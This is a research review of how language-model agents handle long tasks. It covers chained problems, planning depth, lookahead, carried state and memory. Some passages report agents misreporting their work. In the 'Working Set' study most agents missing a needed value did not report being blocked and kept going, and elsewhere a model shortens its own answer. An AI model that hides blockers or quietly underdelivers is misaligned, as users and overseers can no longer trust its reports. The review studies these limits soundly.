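Three studies build much longer chains and also report how often models succeed at a single step. *h1* (Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues, 2025) links problems from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, so that each problem uses the answer to the one before. In its example, the first problem asks how much Weng earns by babysitting for 50 minutes at $12 an hour. In the second, Betty wants a wallet that costs ten times that amount. She has half the price, her parents give her $15 and her grandparents give her twice as much as her parents, and the model has to calculate how much more she needs. In the third, James writes a letter with that many pages to each of two friends twice a week, and the model has to calculate how many pages he writes in a year. The answers are 10, 5 and 1,040, and only the last one counts.

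Qwen-2.5-3B Instruct, a small model, solved 82.8% of single problems. If its errors were independent, it should have solved 68.5% of two-problem chains, but it solved 35.1%. It solved 20.1% of chains of three and 3.6% of chains of five. Motwani and colleagues describe this with the formula

sⱼ = p σⱼ sⱼ₋₁

where sⱼ is the chance that everything is still correct after step j, p is the success rate on a single problem, and σⱼ is the model's reliability at whatever else a chain of that length requires, such as keeping track of earlier answers. If σⱼ were always 1, the formula would reduce to the product. The results for two problems imply that σ₂ is about 0.51, so adding a link nearly halved the model's chance of success beyond what the second problem's own difficulty would explain.

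This test requires every step to be right, so the comparison with the product is fair. But the model never got the same problems as a separate list, so σ also includes any difficulty that comes from a longer prompt. Substituting earlier answers also changes the numbers, which may make some problems harder. For another set of problems, the researchers avoided this by rewriting a number as a calculation on the previous answer without changing its value. Comparing those chains with equally long lists of the original problems, and requiring every answer to be right, would be almost exactly the clean test described above.

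*ProgramDistill* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested nine much stronger models on software. Each task was a web application with the code behind certain behaviours removed, and an agent had to restore those behaviours. The agent could use an intact copy of the application but not see its code. Some behaviours depend on others. For example, a user has to log in before creating a card and create the card before editing it. The restoration depth is the number of removed behaviours in one such chain. An agent passes only if a script can replay the whole chain. The models' average score fell from 83.4% at depth 1 to 23.1% at depth 8.

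The models did worse than independent errors would suggest. Multiplying the single-step rates for each model and then averaging the results predicts at least 33%. Using the average single-step rate instead gives 0.834⁸, or 23.4%, which is almost exactly the observed average, but this method predicts too low a figure because the models differ a lot. Claude Opus 5, for example, fell from 96% to 32%, while the product predicts 72%.

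Kim and colleagues checked whether longer prompts could explain the fall in scores. The median prompt length at each step rose from 47,500 tokens at depth 1 to 107,500 at depth 8, but most of the increase came by depth 4, and scores kept falling after that. Scores also fell with depth among runs of similar average prompt length, from 82.6% to 24.2% for runs with 40,000 to 80,000 tokens and from 54.5% to 23.1% for those with 120,000 to 200,000. This is good evidence that prompt length isn't the whole explanation, although the agents' behaviour partly determined how long each run's prompts became.

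However, the amount of work also grew with depth. Between depths 1 and 8, the code to restore grew 9.3-fold, while the number of steps the agents took only about doubled, from 124 to 251. They looked at the intact application about a quarter as often for each behaviour they had to restore. Agents that check less when there is more to do would also do badly on eight unrelated repairs.

It's also doubtful that the eight repairs form a chain for the agent. A user has to log in before creating a card, but a programmer can often write the code for these two steps in either order. The order matters mainly in testing, because a broken login blocks everything after it. A comparison with eight behaviours removed from separate branches of the same application would show how much of the fall comes from dependency. The researchers could probably build one, since their applications branch widely.

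The third study found the opposite pattern. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on chains of up to 20 subtasks in simulated business software, which the agent uses through an API, an interface that lets programs send each other requests. In one subtask, a nightly download fails because the agent's access token has expired, so the agent has to renew the token and then fetch the current reading. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the subtasks when they were given individually. Multiplying that rate across 20 subtasks gives an expected pass rate of about 35% for 20-subtask chains, but GPT-5.5 passed 72.7% of them.

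| Source | Model | Steps | Success on one step | Predicted from the product | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motwani and colleagues | Qwen-2.5-3B Instruct | 2 | 82.8% | 68.5% | 35.1% |
| Motwani and colleagues | Qwen-2.5-3B Instruct | 5 | 82.8% | 38.9% | 3.6% |
| Kim and colleagues | Claude Opus 5 | 8 | 96% | 72% | 32% |
| Kim and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol | 8 | 92% | 51% | 32% |
| Wan and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | 20 | 94.9% | 35% | 72.7% |

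### Twenty subtasks that may not be twenty steps

In all three studies, success falls as the number of steps grows, which would happen even if the steps were independent. The results differ on whether it falls faster or more slowly than it would with independent steps, and much of this difference probably comes from grading.

An agent in the API benchmark gets one instruction describing the goal at the end of the chain. The grader checks the final answer, the final state of the software, and only those earlier results that later steps depend on. Wan and colleagues deliberately kept these dependencies sparse, so an agent can skip many of the subtasks. The median successful run on a 20-subtask chain made only 14 tool calls, fewer than one per subtask. If each subtask has a 94.9% chance of success, a 72.7% chance of passing corresponds to about six subtasks, not twenty. In the maths chains,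 by contrast, every answer feeds into the final one, so the model can't skip any.

Wan and colleagues accept that selective grading is part of the explanation, and suggest that success is also correlated within a run, so a model that handles the early parts of a simulated business tends to handle the later parts. Their data supports this and suggests that length had little to do with many of the failures. Across the nine businesses they consider free of suspect tasks, the 19 models passed 74.4% of the 20-subtask runs, compared with 92.9% of single subtasks. But two of the nine, with pass rates of 4.2% and 17.9% on the long runs, account for 169 of the 219 failures. In the other seven, the models passed about 92% of the long runs, roughly the same as for single subtasks.

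In most of the failures in those two businesses, the agent put the software into the right state but then gave a wrong or incomplete final answer. This resembles the traps that one reader of Greenblatt's post proposed. The researchers excluded two other simulated businesses, in which no model passed a 20-subtask run and the grader checked intermediate steps that the instruction didn't mention. With those two included, the pass rate at 20 subtasks is 60.9%.

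Grading does not explain all of the difference between the two studies. At a chain length of two, where there is little to skip, the models in the API benchmark matched the product (84.4% observed against 84.3% predicted), while the small model in the maths study reached only about half of it. Model size and the need to carry an exact number from one problem to the next are both plausible reasons, but neither study varies one while holding the other fixed.

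### Steps that arrive one turn at a time

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tried to remove every difficulty except carrying out steps in order. Their prompt contains a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model receives one or more of the words, looks up their numbers and adds them to a running total. The model needs no outside knowledge and doesn't have to plan. In the main experiment, it gets one word per turn and has to give the updated total without writing out any reasoning.

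Nearly all the models got the first total right almost every time, but even for the best of them, Qwen3-32B, the chance of an error-free run fell below 50% within 15 turns. With a constant accuracy of 99% on each step, that chance would not fall to 50% until turn 69. The models' accuracy declined as the run went on, which is another case of a chain doing worse than its first step suggests.

To find out why, the researchers made a chosen share of the model's earlier totals wrong, keeping the number of steps and the length of the text the same, and measured its accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy fell as the share of wrong totals rose, even though a turn counts as correct if the model adds the right amount to whatever total came before. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning, a model's tendency to make more mistakes after seeing its own earlier ones. Very large models were almost perfect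 at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they also got worse as it filled with errors. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering didn't have the problem. Showing a model only its most recent turns also helped, which works in this task because the running total contains everything the model needs from the past.

This is the best-controlled result of the seven studies, but it concerns mistakes in the history, not dependencies. It still matters for long tasks because an agent's early errors usually stay in its context.

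Another experiment kept the total number of steps fixed and varied how many words arrived per turn. No setting was best for every family of models. Qwen3-32B did worse with many short turns than with fewer, longer ones. Gemma3-12B did best with the shortest and longest turns and badly in between. The work was identical throughout, so the way a task divides into turns can apparently help one model and hurt another.

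The running total is serial only because the words arrive in turns. If the model gets the whole list at once, it can look up all the numbers independently and add them in any grouping, just as processors can add 1,024 numbers in ten levels. Even when the words arrive in turns, the next word does not depend on the model's answer, and the model could ignore its earlier totals and add the numbers for all the words from the start. In METR's debugging example, by contrast, reorganising the inputs would not remove the wait for each repair.

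Sinha and colleagues also measured how many words a reasoning model could handle in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. In 2025, GPT-5 reached 2,176 and Claude 4 Sonnet 432. These figures, the best known from the study, show how much careful repetition a model can do rather than how long a chain it can follow, because the sums involve a lot of work but have a short span.

The researchers recognised this and repeated the test with products of 2 × 2 matrices (small grids of four numbers). In theory, a network can add a list of any length in a fixed number of layers, while mathematicians generally believe that multiplying a list of matrices takes more layers as the list grows. Without written reasoning, no model could multiply even two matrices. Matrix products can still be regrouped, so a solver could multiply 1,024 matrices in ten rounds by combining neighbouring pairs in each round.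 The task is therefore more sequential than a sum, but not an irreducible chain.

### What training on chains changes

Training removes some of the difficulty with dependent steps. Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on ALFWorld by reinforcement learning, using JEV to score each action after the attempt had ended, when JEV could see what the action had led to. The trained model completed 86.8% of the evaluation tasks with ordered subgoals and 82.9% of all the evaluation tasks, so ordered tasks were no harder for it than the others. JEV itself completed only 14.7% of the ordered tasks when it chose the actions. The large gap in the earlier comparison therefore depends on the models as well as the tasks.

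Motwani and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-3B Instruct on their maths chains, starting with single problems and lengthening the chains one problem at a time to five. The model got a reward only when its final answer was right. Its success rate rose from 35.1% to 58.5% on chains of two, and from 3.6% to 9.8% on chains of five. It also solved 2.2% of chains of eight, up from none, though it had never trained on chains that long.

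The same amount of training on single problems raised success on them to 86.8% but left chains of two at 37.1%, which supports the claim that chains need a skill that single problems don't teach. Training only on chains of five also failed, probably because the model almost never reached a right answer and so got hardly any reward to learn from. Even after the full training, the model solved 58.5% of chains of two, below the 74% predicted by the product of its single-problem rates.

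The researchers then tested the model on other material:

| Test | Before training | After training on single problems | After training on chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (harder maths problems) | 64.2% | 66.2% | 69.2% |
| AIME 2024 (a competition exam) | 5.1% | 6.9% | 10.5% |
| Propositional logic | 22.9% | 12.4% | 47.1% |
| LongBench-v2 (questions on long documents) | 35.0% | 35.3% | 37.9% |
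| Hash-hop (following shuffled chains of random codes) | 16.0% | 14.8% | 18.7% |

Results fell from 3.7% to 2.6% on geometry problems and from 76.2% to 74.9% on the Game of Life simulation. The gain on Hash-hop, the test closest to a pure chain, is under three percentage points, while the gain on propositional logic is much larger. If training had mainly taught the model to follow dependencies, one might expect the biggest improvement on Hash-hop.

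The model in the middle column also appears to have trained for 200 steps, while the full sequence of chains took 1,000, so some of the difference may come from extra training. No model trained on lists of separate problems, so the results don't show whether long exercises help even when their parts are unlinked.

An analysis by Motwani and colleagues bears more directly on depth. They drew each AIME problem as a task graph of calculations and measured its span, which they call height, and its width, the number of values a solver must track at once. The problems that the original model could solve had an average height of 6.75 and width of 8. Those that only the trained model could solve were deeper and narrower, with an average height of 10.3 and width of 4.7. We would expect this difference if training on chains mainly helped the model work through long sequences of steps. But a model that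 scores about 10% on this exam solves few problems, so each average is based on only a handful.

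## How far ahead a decision must look

Planning depth is the number of future steps a solver must consider to make the present choice correctly. Many tasks require choosing between paths, and an option that looks good now may turn out badly several steps later. In a chain of linked maths problems, the solver never faces such a choice because each step follows from the one before. A short task can have a greater planning depth than a very long one.

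In the Tower of Hanoi, a stack of discs of different sizes sits on the first of three pegs. The solver has to move the stack to the third peg, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 20 discs take 1,048,575 moves, which must be made one after another. Yet the solver never has to think ahead, because a simple rule gives every move. When the number of discs is even, every odd-numbered move takes the smallest disc one peg to the right (or from the third peg back to the first), and every even-numbered move is the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disc.

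In chess, a forced checkmate in six takes only eleven moves, counting Black's five replies. But White can be sure the first move works only after finding an answer to every defence. Even if each player had just three sensible moves at every turn, there would be 3¹¹ = 177,147 lines of play.

| | The current state shows the right step | The right step depends on what happens much later |
|---|---|---|
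| Short chain | Correcting the spelling in 10,000 separate letters | Forcing checkmate in six moves |
| Long chain | Solving the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs | Moving a hospital's records to a new system over a year |

The hospital's project is long in both senses. In the first week, the staff have to decide how the new system will identify patients. If their choice doesn't work for people who arrive without papers, they may not find out until ten months later, when they add the emergency department's records.

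Like the span, planning depth depends on the solver. A player who knew the exact value of every chess position would only have to compare the positions one move away. For real players, recognising patterns partly substitutes for this knowledge. *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* (2026) labels each chess puzzle with the shallowest search at which the chess engine Stockfish prefers the right move. On the 462 puzzles that need a depth of six or more, a video model found the right first move 42.2% of the time, compared with 20.6% for a rule that looks one move ahead. Its accuracy did not keep falling as the required depth rose from 2 to 30. *Depth or Description?* (2026) reports a similar result for a simulated task in which a planner chooses which questions to ask. With the right summary of the situation, scoring one question at a time did as well as searching to the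 end.

### Undo, tests and irreversible steps

Suppose a programmer must choose among three software libraries, and a bad one's faults appear only after five steps of work. If she can't go back, she has to foresee those five steps. If she can restore an earlier version of her code, she can try all three in at most 15 steps without foreseeing anything. If a test exposes the fault after one step, she needs at most three steps to try them all. Undo and tests therefore lower planning depth, but they add work and turns.

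*From Events to Reasoning* (2026) gives a small example of this exchange. A rule-based controller completed all ten test tasks whether it looked 0, 8 or 16 steps ahead. Looking ahead only reduced the number of steps it took. On the eight solvable tasks, the controller took 94 steps without lookahead, 32 of them irrelevant, and 56 steps with a lookahead of 16, none irrelevant. These counts leave out the computation used for the lookahead itself. Fresh feedback can also make up for shallow search. In *Look Ahead* (2026), a study of search for embodied agents such as robots, a larger search did best when the controller replanned often, but its advantage disappeared when the controller committed to long sequences of actions.

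Irreversible actions remove these substitutes. Once the hospital has deleted its old records, it can't test a different way of identifying patients. Grading rules can have the same effect. *Think Fast* (2026) tests models without written reasoning. One of its tasks is the Tower of London, a puzzle in which the solver rearranges three coloured balls on pegs. Each puzzle takes one to seven moves, and the scorer accepts only a shortest solution, so a solver that moves a ball, sees that it is in the way and puts it back fails the puzzle.

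Looking too few steps ahead can be as bad as not looking ahead at all. *AquaMend* (2026) tests agents that can run probes to check uncertain beliefs, where some probes are useful only in combination. With four beliefs, a planner that looked three steps ahead matched the best possible result, and one that looked two steps ahead did worse. With six, both planners did exactly as badly as one with no lookahead, because neither looked far enough ahead to detect the probes' benefit.

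### Apple's puzzles

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), a study from Apple, tested models that write out their reasoning, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, on four puzzles that become harder with more pieces. A program checked every move. The puzzles were Tower of Hanoi, Checker Jumping, River Crossing and Blocks World. In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers in a row have to swap sides around a single empty space. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there. In Blocks World, the model has to rearrange stacked blocks.

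On every puzzle, accuracy fell to almost zero beyond some size. The reasoning models began to collapse at seven or eight discs in the Tower of Hanoi (127 or 255 moves), at four checkers of each colour (24 moves) and at three actor-agent pairs (11 moves). Near these sizes, they also began to write less reasoning, although most runs were well below the length limit.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written mostly by Claude Opus, argues that the collapse came from the design of the tests. At about ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens is enough for only 12 or 13 discs. The models failed well below that size, so Lawsen suggests that they cut long answers short, and mentions one that stopped "to avoid making this too long". In a later version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues reply that the first wrong move usually came early, at around move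 40 of 255 with eight discs. This reply is convincing for the sizes where the collapse began, since a model that merely stopped early would not have made an illegal or useless move first.

Lawsen also pointed out that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs with a three-person boat, yet the researchers had counted these cases as failures. The researchers have since dropped them, but performance still collapses at three pairs, which is solvable.

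Lawsen also objects that solution length is a poor measure of difficulty, because each move in the Tower of Hanoi takes almost no thought. When Lawsen asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 discs, nearly all the answers were right, though there were few trials. Shojaee and colleagues reply that such programs are probably in the training data, and that their study was meant to test whether models could carry out the steps themselves.

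That exchange and one of Apple's own experiments suggest that the Tower of Hanoi results reflect trouble with execution more than planning. When the researchers put the solution method in the prompt, the models still failed at about the same puzzle size, so they weren't failing for lack of a plan. The same happened with Checker Jumping.

River Crossing is better evidence about planning than the Tower of Hanoi. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect on the 31 moves of a five-disc tower, but on River Crossing it produced valid moves only up to about the fourth. Halfway through the three-pair solution, two people must go back to the starting bank, which looks like a step away from the goal. But the models may also have failed because they checked the safety rule badly, or because, as Shojaee and colleagues suggest, they had seen few examples of this puzzle in training.

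### A million moves without a mistake

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) set out to test execution alone in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. They gave the 20-disc tower to GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that does not reason at length, and asked for one move per call. Each prompt contained the general strategy, the current position of the discs and the previous move. The model replied with the next move and the new position, and the system passed both to the next call.

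On a puzzle of this length, one error per thousand moves would ruin almost every attempt. The system therefore asked for each move several times, until one answer was k votes ahead of any other. If each answer is right with probability p, and all the wrong answers agree with each other (the worst case), the chance of getting all s moves right is

(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)⁻ˢ

With p = 99.9% and s = 1,048,575, this chance is practically zero for a lead of one vote, 35% for a lead of two and 99.9% for a lead of three. Meyerson and colleagues required a lead of three. The system also discarded any reply that had the wrong format or exceeded 750 tokens, because the error rate rose to about one in ten in replies longer than about 700 tokens. All 1,048,575 moves were right, though one took 18 rounds of voting.

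This result shows that a weak model can complete a very long chain of steps. It shows almost nothing about planning, because the strategy was in every prompt. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this, and distinguish "insights", such as finding a strategy, from execution. The Tower of Hanoi is also unusually easy to divide into separate steps. The position of 20 discs fits in one line of text, and anyone can work out a move from its number alone. The researchers used this to estimate the error rate from randomly chosen moves.

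Voting works only if the right answer is more common than any wrong one. If a tempting wrong move gets 60% of the votes and the right one gets 40%, voting until one move leads by three picks the right move only 23% of the time.

In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, answer questions by following links through a graph of facts, for example from a film to its director to her birthplace. Choosing the best-scoring link at each step worked on short paths, but accuracy fell quickly on longer ones. Keeping several promising paths at once helped only a little, while simulating where each link would lead before choosing one helped much more. The first two methods often took a "trap", a link that scored well but led to a poor result. When the researchers made the model take the right first link, all the methods did equally well, and when they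 made it take a trap, all of them failed.

They also prove that a solver which relies only on step-by-step scores can do arbitrarily badly, because the option with the lower score may lead to the largest reward. The proof is correct, but it treats a reasoning model as a solver that never considers consequences, and a model can consider them in its chain of thought.

### Lookahead with and without written reasoning

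*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) directly varies how far ahead a model must plan. The model is given a list of the links in a graph, in which several branches of equal length lead from a starting point. It is also given the end point of one branch and asked for the first step towards it. Because the branches all look alike near the start, the model can beat guessing only by tracing the whole branch.

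| Model | Longest branch on which it beat guessing |
|---|---|
| Small transformer trained from scratch | 3 steps |
| GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned on one branch length | 5 steps |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off, no examples | 5 steps |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off, examples in the prompt | 7 steps |
| Models trained to trace the branch in writing | 20 steps (the longest tried) |

Seven steps is a generous figure for GPT-5.4, because a model was credited with a depth if it beat guessing for only one of the five numbers of branches tested. The limit also reflects what the models learned in training. No model trained on branches of exactly six, seven or eight steps did better than chance, but GPT-4o could handle eight steps after training on shorter branches.

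Learning to trace the branch in writing took only 20 rounds of training. A solver that starts from the end point finds one link back at each step, so the written version requires no choices. In this task, writing replaces a decision that requires looking 20 steps ahead with a chain of 20 easy steps.

Written reasoning may help less when the solver has to compare many possible futures. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had 27 models play each other at a board game won by the first player to get four pieces in a row. For 14 of the models, the researchers could read the full reasoning and extract every line of play it considered. The deepest line averaged 1 to 3.5 moves ahead, depending on the model. Earlier work, using a different method, estimated 4 to 6 moves for people. Models that considered more candidate moves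 won more often, but once the researchers controlled for this, looking further ahead made no clear difference.

The researchers then deleted parts of three models' reasoning and asked for the move again. Deleting everything about the chosen move changed the models' choice in 32% to 60% of cases. Restoring only the paragraphs about the move's immediate consequences reduced this to between 2.5% and 4.5%, and restoring the deeper analysis as well made almost no further difference. This suggests that the models wrote out deep lookahead without using it. However, a paragraph about the immediate move may already contain the conclusion of the deeper analysis. The study also covers only one game.

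Newer models do well on some of the older puzzles. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) found that Gemini 3.0 Pro, with reasoning on, consistently produced near-shortest plans in Blocks World and in a disguised version of it. Its reasoning grew by a constant number of tokens per step. This is a large improvement on the Apple results, but Blocks World is a weak test of deep search because simple methods quickly find near-shortest plans.

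Without written reasoning, models do some planning, though rarely over long distances. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) reports that when Qwen-3 models were going to write "an accountant", they already represented "accountant" internally as they wrote "an". But when completing rhyming couplets, even the larger models seldom planned far ahead.

### Why planning may need a long chain

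The theory of parallel computing offers one reason why lookahead is hard to do all at once. A Markov decision process describes a situation in which an agent repeatedly chooses an action, chance determines what state comes next, and each step brings a reward. When the number of steps is fixed, the standard method starts at the end and works backwards:

V(s, t) = max over a of [r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′, t + 1)]

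V(s, t) is the highest total reward the agent can expect from state s at step t, r is the immediate reward for action a, and P gives the chance of reaching each next state s′. With 1,000 states and 50 steps, the method must compute 50,000 values. A thousand workers could compute all the values for one step at once, but each step's values depend on those of the next step, so this method takes 50 rounds however many workers there are.

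Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that planning in Markov decision processes is P-complete, so it is among the efficiently solvable problems that seem to be inherently sequential. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, restate this in terms of circuits, which are networks of simple operations. A circuit's depth is the length of its longest path from input to output. Under widely believed but unproven conjectures, no low-depth circuit can solve the planning problem. Brown-Cohen and colleagues infer that a neural network of limited depth would struggle to do much planning in a single pass, before it writes anything down.

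Like other results of this kind, the theorem does not give a number of steps for a particular model. It also depends on actions having random outcomes. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed that highly parallel methods exist when the outcome of every action is certain, as it is in the branch-tracing task, so the theorem does not explain why GPT-5.4 stopped at seven steps.

### Planning depth or chain length as the limit

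The strongest argument that planning depth is the main limit on agents is that engineers have fewer remedies for it than for long chains of steps. They can make a long chain reliable by checking each step or taking a vote, as in the million-move run, but voting makes a misjudgement more likely to be chosen when the voters share it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed on an 11-move puzzle after near-perfect results on a 31-move one, which also suggests that the number of steps did not cause the failure. In the fact-graph experiment, the first choice alone decided whether the methods did equally well or failed together.

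But models also fail on long chains that require no planning. In Sinha and colleagues' running-total experiment, the models never had to choose between paths, but their accuracy fell over successive turns. Giving models the solution to the Tower of Hanoi didn't change the point at which their performance collapsed. In the one experiment that directly compares lookahead with and without written reasoning, written reasoning extended it from 7 steps to at least 20. Agents also now do much of their work on computers, where they can usually restore a file and try again.

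For software work with good tests, chain length therefore seems more likely than planning depth to be the limit. Planning depth probably matters more where feedback comes late and actions are irreversible, as in the hospital's project, but the evidence for this comes almost entirely from puzzles and small models.

Nobody seems to have varied both the length of a task and how far ahead its decisions must look on the same current model. An experiment could do this by joining the branching graphs end to end and forbidding the agent to turn back. Twenty graphs with 3-step branches and three graphs with 20-step branches both take 60 moves to cross, but the agent has to look 3 steps ahead in the first case and 20 in the second. The scoring would have to correct for luck, because guessing three choices correctly is much easier than guessing twenty.

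## How much must be remembered, and for how long

A decision can depend on what lies many steps ahead, and it also depends on what the agent learned earlier and must still have available. Dependency distance is the number of steps between when a piece of information arises and when a later step needs it. Carried state is the information that workers in a relay have to pass on. Both differ from the span, as three tasks of 100 steps show.

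In the running-total task, an agent receives 100 numbers one at a time and gives the new total after each. It computes each total from the previous one, so the chain has 100 steps, although a solver could shorten it by regrouping the additions. The agent has to remember only the latest total, and only until the next step.

In the setting task, an agent corrects the spelling on 98 web pages. At step 3 it learns that the company's database uses port 5433 instead of the usual 5432, and at step 97 it must write a script that connects to the database. The span is only two steps, but the dependency distance is 94.

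In the redesign, an agent rebuilds a shop's order system through 100 decisions, each restricting all later ones. If it decides at step 5 to store prices in cents, the tax calculation at step 40 and the refunds at step 88 have to use cents too. The task graph has 4,950 arrows (100 × 99 / 2), compared with 99 for the running total and one for the setting task.

| Task | Span | Longest dependency distance | Carried state | Typical failure |
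|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running total | 100 | 1 | One number | A slip that spoils every later total |
| Setting | 2 | 94 | One number, kept for 94 steps | A forgotten fact |
| Redesign | 100 | 99 | Grows with every decision | Decisions that contradict each other |

In an actual run, the dependency distance also depends on what the agent does. *TIDE* (2026) measures it in the household simulation ALFWorld by counting the steps between when an agent last sees an object and when it uses that object. An agent can shorten this distance by going back to look, just as the agent in the setting task could look up the port again at step 96.

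### Measuring carried state in bits

Mehrotra, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Dude, Where's My State?*, define exactly how much state an agent must carry past a given point in a task. They call two possible histories up to that point equivalent if the correct outputs afterward would be the same for any later inputs. If there are N groups of equivalent histories, the agent must carry at least log₂ N bits. With fewer, it would be in the same state after two histories that require different outputs.

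In their example, an agent has explored a program with a time-zone bug and now only has to name the file to edit and say whether the program should return dates with or without a time zone. Six different explorations lead to only four answers, so two bits of memory are enough, however much the agent has read.

An agent keeping a running total of up to four digits has to remember about 13 bits (log₂ 10,000) at every point. Mehrotra and colleagues also use a harder version, in which each step adds a new number to two of the last 16 results, and the agent learns which two only when the step arrives. The arithmetic is hardly more difficult, but the agent has to remember all 16 results, or about 213 bits. In the redesign, if every decision has four options and any decision may matter later, the agent has to remember two more bits after each one, which adds up to 198 bits before the last decision.

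These are tiny amounts, since 198 bits would fit in a short line of text. An agent usually has room for what it needs, but it may not know what that is. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) proves that the length of the shortest sufficient summary depends on which questions it will later be used to answer. That length equals the length of the shortest single message that would let another person answer them. An agent in the middle of a task rarely knows those questions, just as the debugging engineer could not know that she should write down the slow request.

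### A slip, a forgotten fact and a contradiction

A mistake in a running total makes every later total wrong, even if the agent makes no further mistakes. Mehrotra and colleagues describe a 64-step run of their harder version in which the agent could not see all the results it needed. It made no arithmetic errors, but it got 19 steps wrong because a result was missing and 26 more because it added numbers that were already wrong. In the simpler task that Sinha and colleagues used, wrong totals in the history also made models without written reasoning more likely to make new mistakes.

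Mehrotra and colleagues tested whether missing information causes failures by having four models store values and recall them later. A model might need any of eight earlier values but could see only four. When the researchers restored the missing value, accuracy on the affected steps was 100%. It was 0% when they added an irrelevant value of the same length and 11.3% when they added nothing.

Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, found the same with coding agents. Each of eight groups of files depended on one value and had four tests. When the researchers withheld the value for two, four, six or all eight groups, the median run passed 24, 16, 8 or none of the 32 tests. With all eight values withheld, the agents reported being blocked in only 17 of 46 trials. Anthropic's Opus did so in all eight of its trials, but GPT-5 never did. In the setting task,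 an agent that has forgotten the port will probably write 5432 and continue without reporting a problem.

Distance alone did no harm in this study. The researchers stated 16 rules once and then gave an agent up to 96 unrelated tasks, one at a time. In all seven trials the agent obeyed every rule to the end, after about 140,000 tokens, without rereading them. This is the closest published test of the setting task, but nothing had left the agent's context, and its own earlier work may have reminded it of the rules. Ordinary runs give weaker evidence that distance may matter. In 4,987 attempts to fix software faults, Mehrotra and colleagues found that, as the distance grew, failed runs returned to the relevant files less often than successful ones. The gap widened by about 5% with each doubling of the distance, though this could be a result of failure rather than a cause.

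Contradictions are harder to prevent, because they can occur even when the agent has both pieces of information in view. Mohammadi and colleagues gave agents a written coding standard that conflicted with the existing code. In all 39 trials the agents followed the standard, even when it required the worse practice. They wrote the better form in 100% of decisions with a good standard, 33% with no standard, and 0% with a bad one. In the redesign, an early note that prices are in dollars could therefore override a later decision to use cents if nobody corrects the note. Because the contradictions were planted in advance, the experiment doesn't show how often agents contradict their own decisions.

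### Tasks whose later parts need the earlier ones

*MemoryArena* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 701 tasks in which later parts depend on earlier ones. Each part takes place in a separate session, after which the agent has only what its memory system kept. That may be the full record, a searchable store or a set of condensed notes. In the shopping tasks, an agent makes six purchases that must fit together, so a 75-inch television rules out a 50-inch stand. In the search tasks, each question adds one condition. Other tasks follow the steps of proofs in maths and physics papers. In the travel tasks, five to eight people join a trip one after another, and each may want to share a dinner with an earlier traveller or stay in a better-rated hotel.

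Agents completed many parts of tasks but few whole tasks. With the full record, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 79% of purchases right but completed only 12% of the six-purchase bundles. If each purchase had an independent 79% chance of being right, it would have completed about 24%. The shortfall could come from early mistakes causing later ones, or from later purchases being harder.

The travel tasks are the closest to the redesign, and all 13 combinations of model and memory system had a success rate of zero on them. No request depends on a chain of more than four, so long chains can't be the reason. A plan has 30 slots for each traveller, which is a lot to keep consistent. The grading is also strict, since an agent that filled each slot correctly 95% of the time would get all 30 right in only about 21% of attempts. The best combination satisfied 62% of the individual constraints. *Harness the Memory*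 (2026) repeated the travel tasks with a much smaller model, which scored between 2.6% and 4.0% on this more lenient measure with every memory method, so better memory made almost no difference for a model of that size.

Chen and Paracha (2026), in *Leto*, tested a memory system on the same benchmark. Leto keeps every conversation in full and indexes it by short facts, each of which points to the passage it came from. It also starts every session with a summary of where the task stands. The researchers compared the pass rate at each position in a chain with that of the same agent without memory:

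| Position in the chain | Gain from Leto over no memory |
|---|---|
| First purchase | 1.3 percentage points |
| Sixth purchase | 7.3 points |
| First search question | 0 points |
| Eighth search question | about 14 points |

Memory should help more at later steps, because they depend on more earlier information, and these figures fit that pattern. But the gain at the first purchase, two of the 150 shopping tasks, must be chance, since there was nothing yet to remember. The gain at the sixth purchase was 11 tasks. Letta, a rival system, gained more than Leto in shopping but only 7.2 points at the eighth search question.

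Leto's success rate, averaged over the five subjects, was 18.3%, compared with 10.6% without memory. This overstates how many chains it completed, because a search task counts as a success if the last question is right, even if earlier ones are wrong. Outside search, Leto completed 19 of 480 chains, or 4%: none of the 150 in shopping, one of the 270 in travel, 8 of the 40 in maths and 10 of the 20 in physics.

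### What happens when the harness summarises the history

Memory systems carry information between sessions. Within one session, the harness carries it forward by summarising the context when the window fills, which engineers call context compaction. In the version *CompactionRL* (2026) describes, the run resumes from the summary and a few recent turns. Some harnesses summarise at fixed intervals instead. According to *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026), this often erases information the agent still needs for its current subgoal. A long run may be compacted several times, and *RECAP* (2026) points out that each new summary condenses the previous one.

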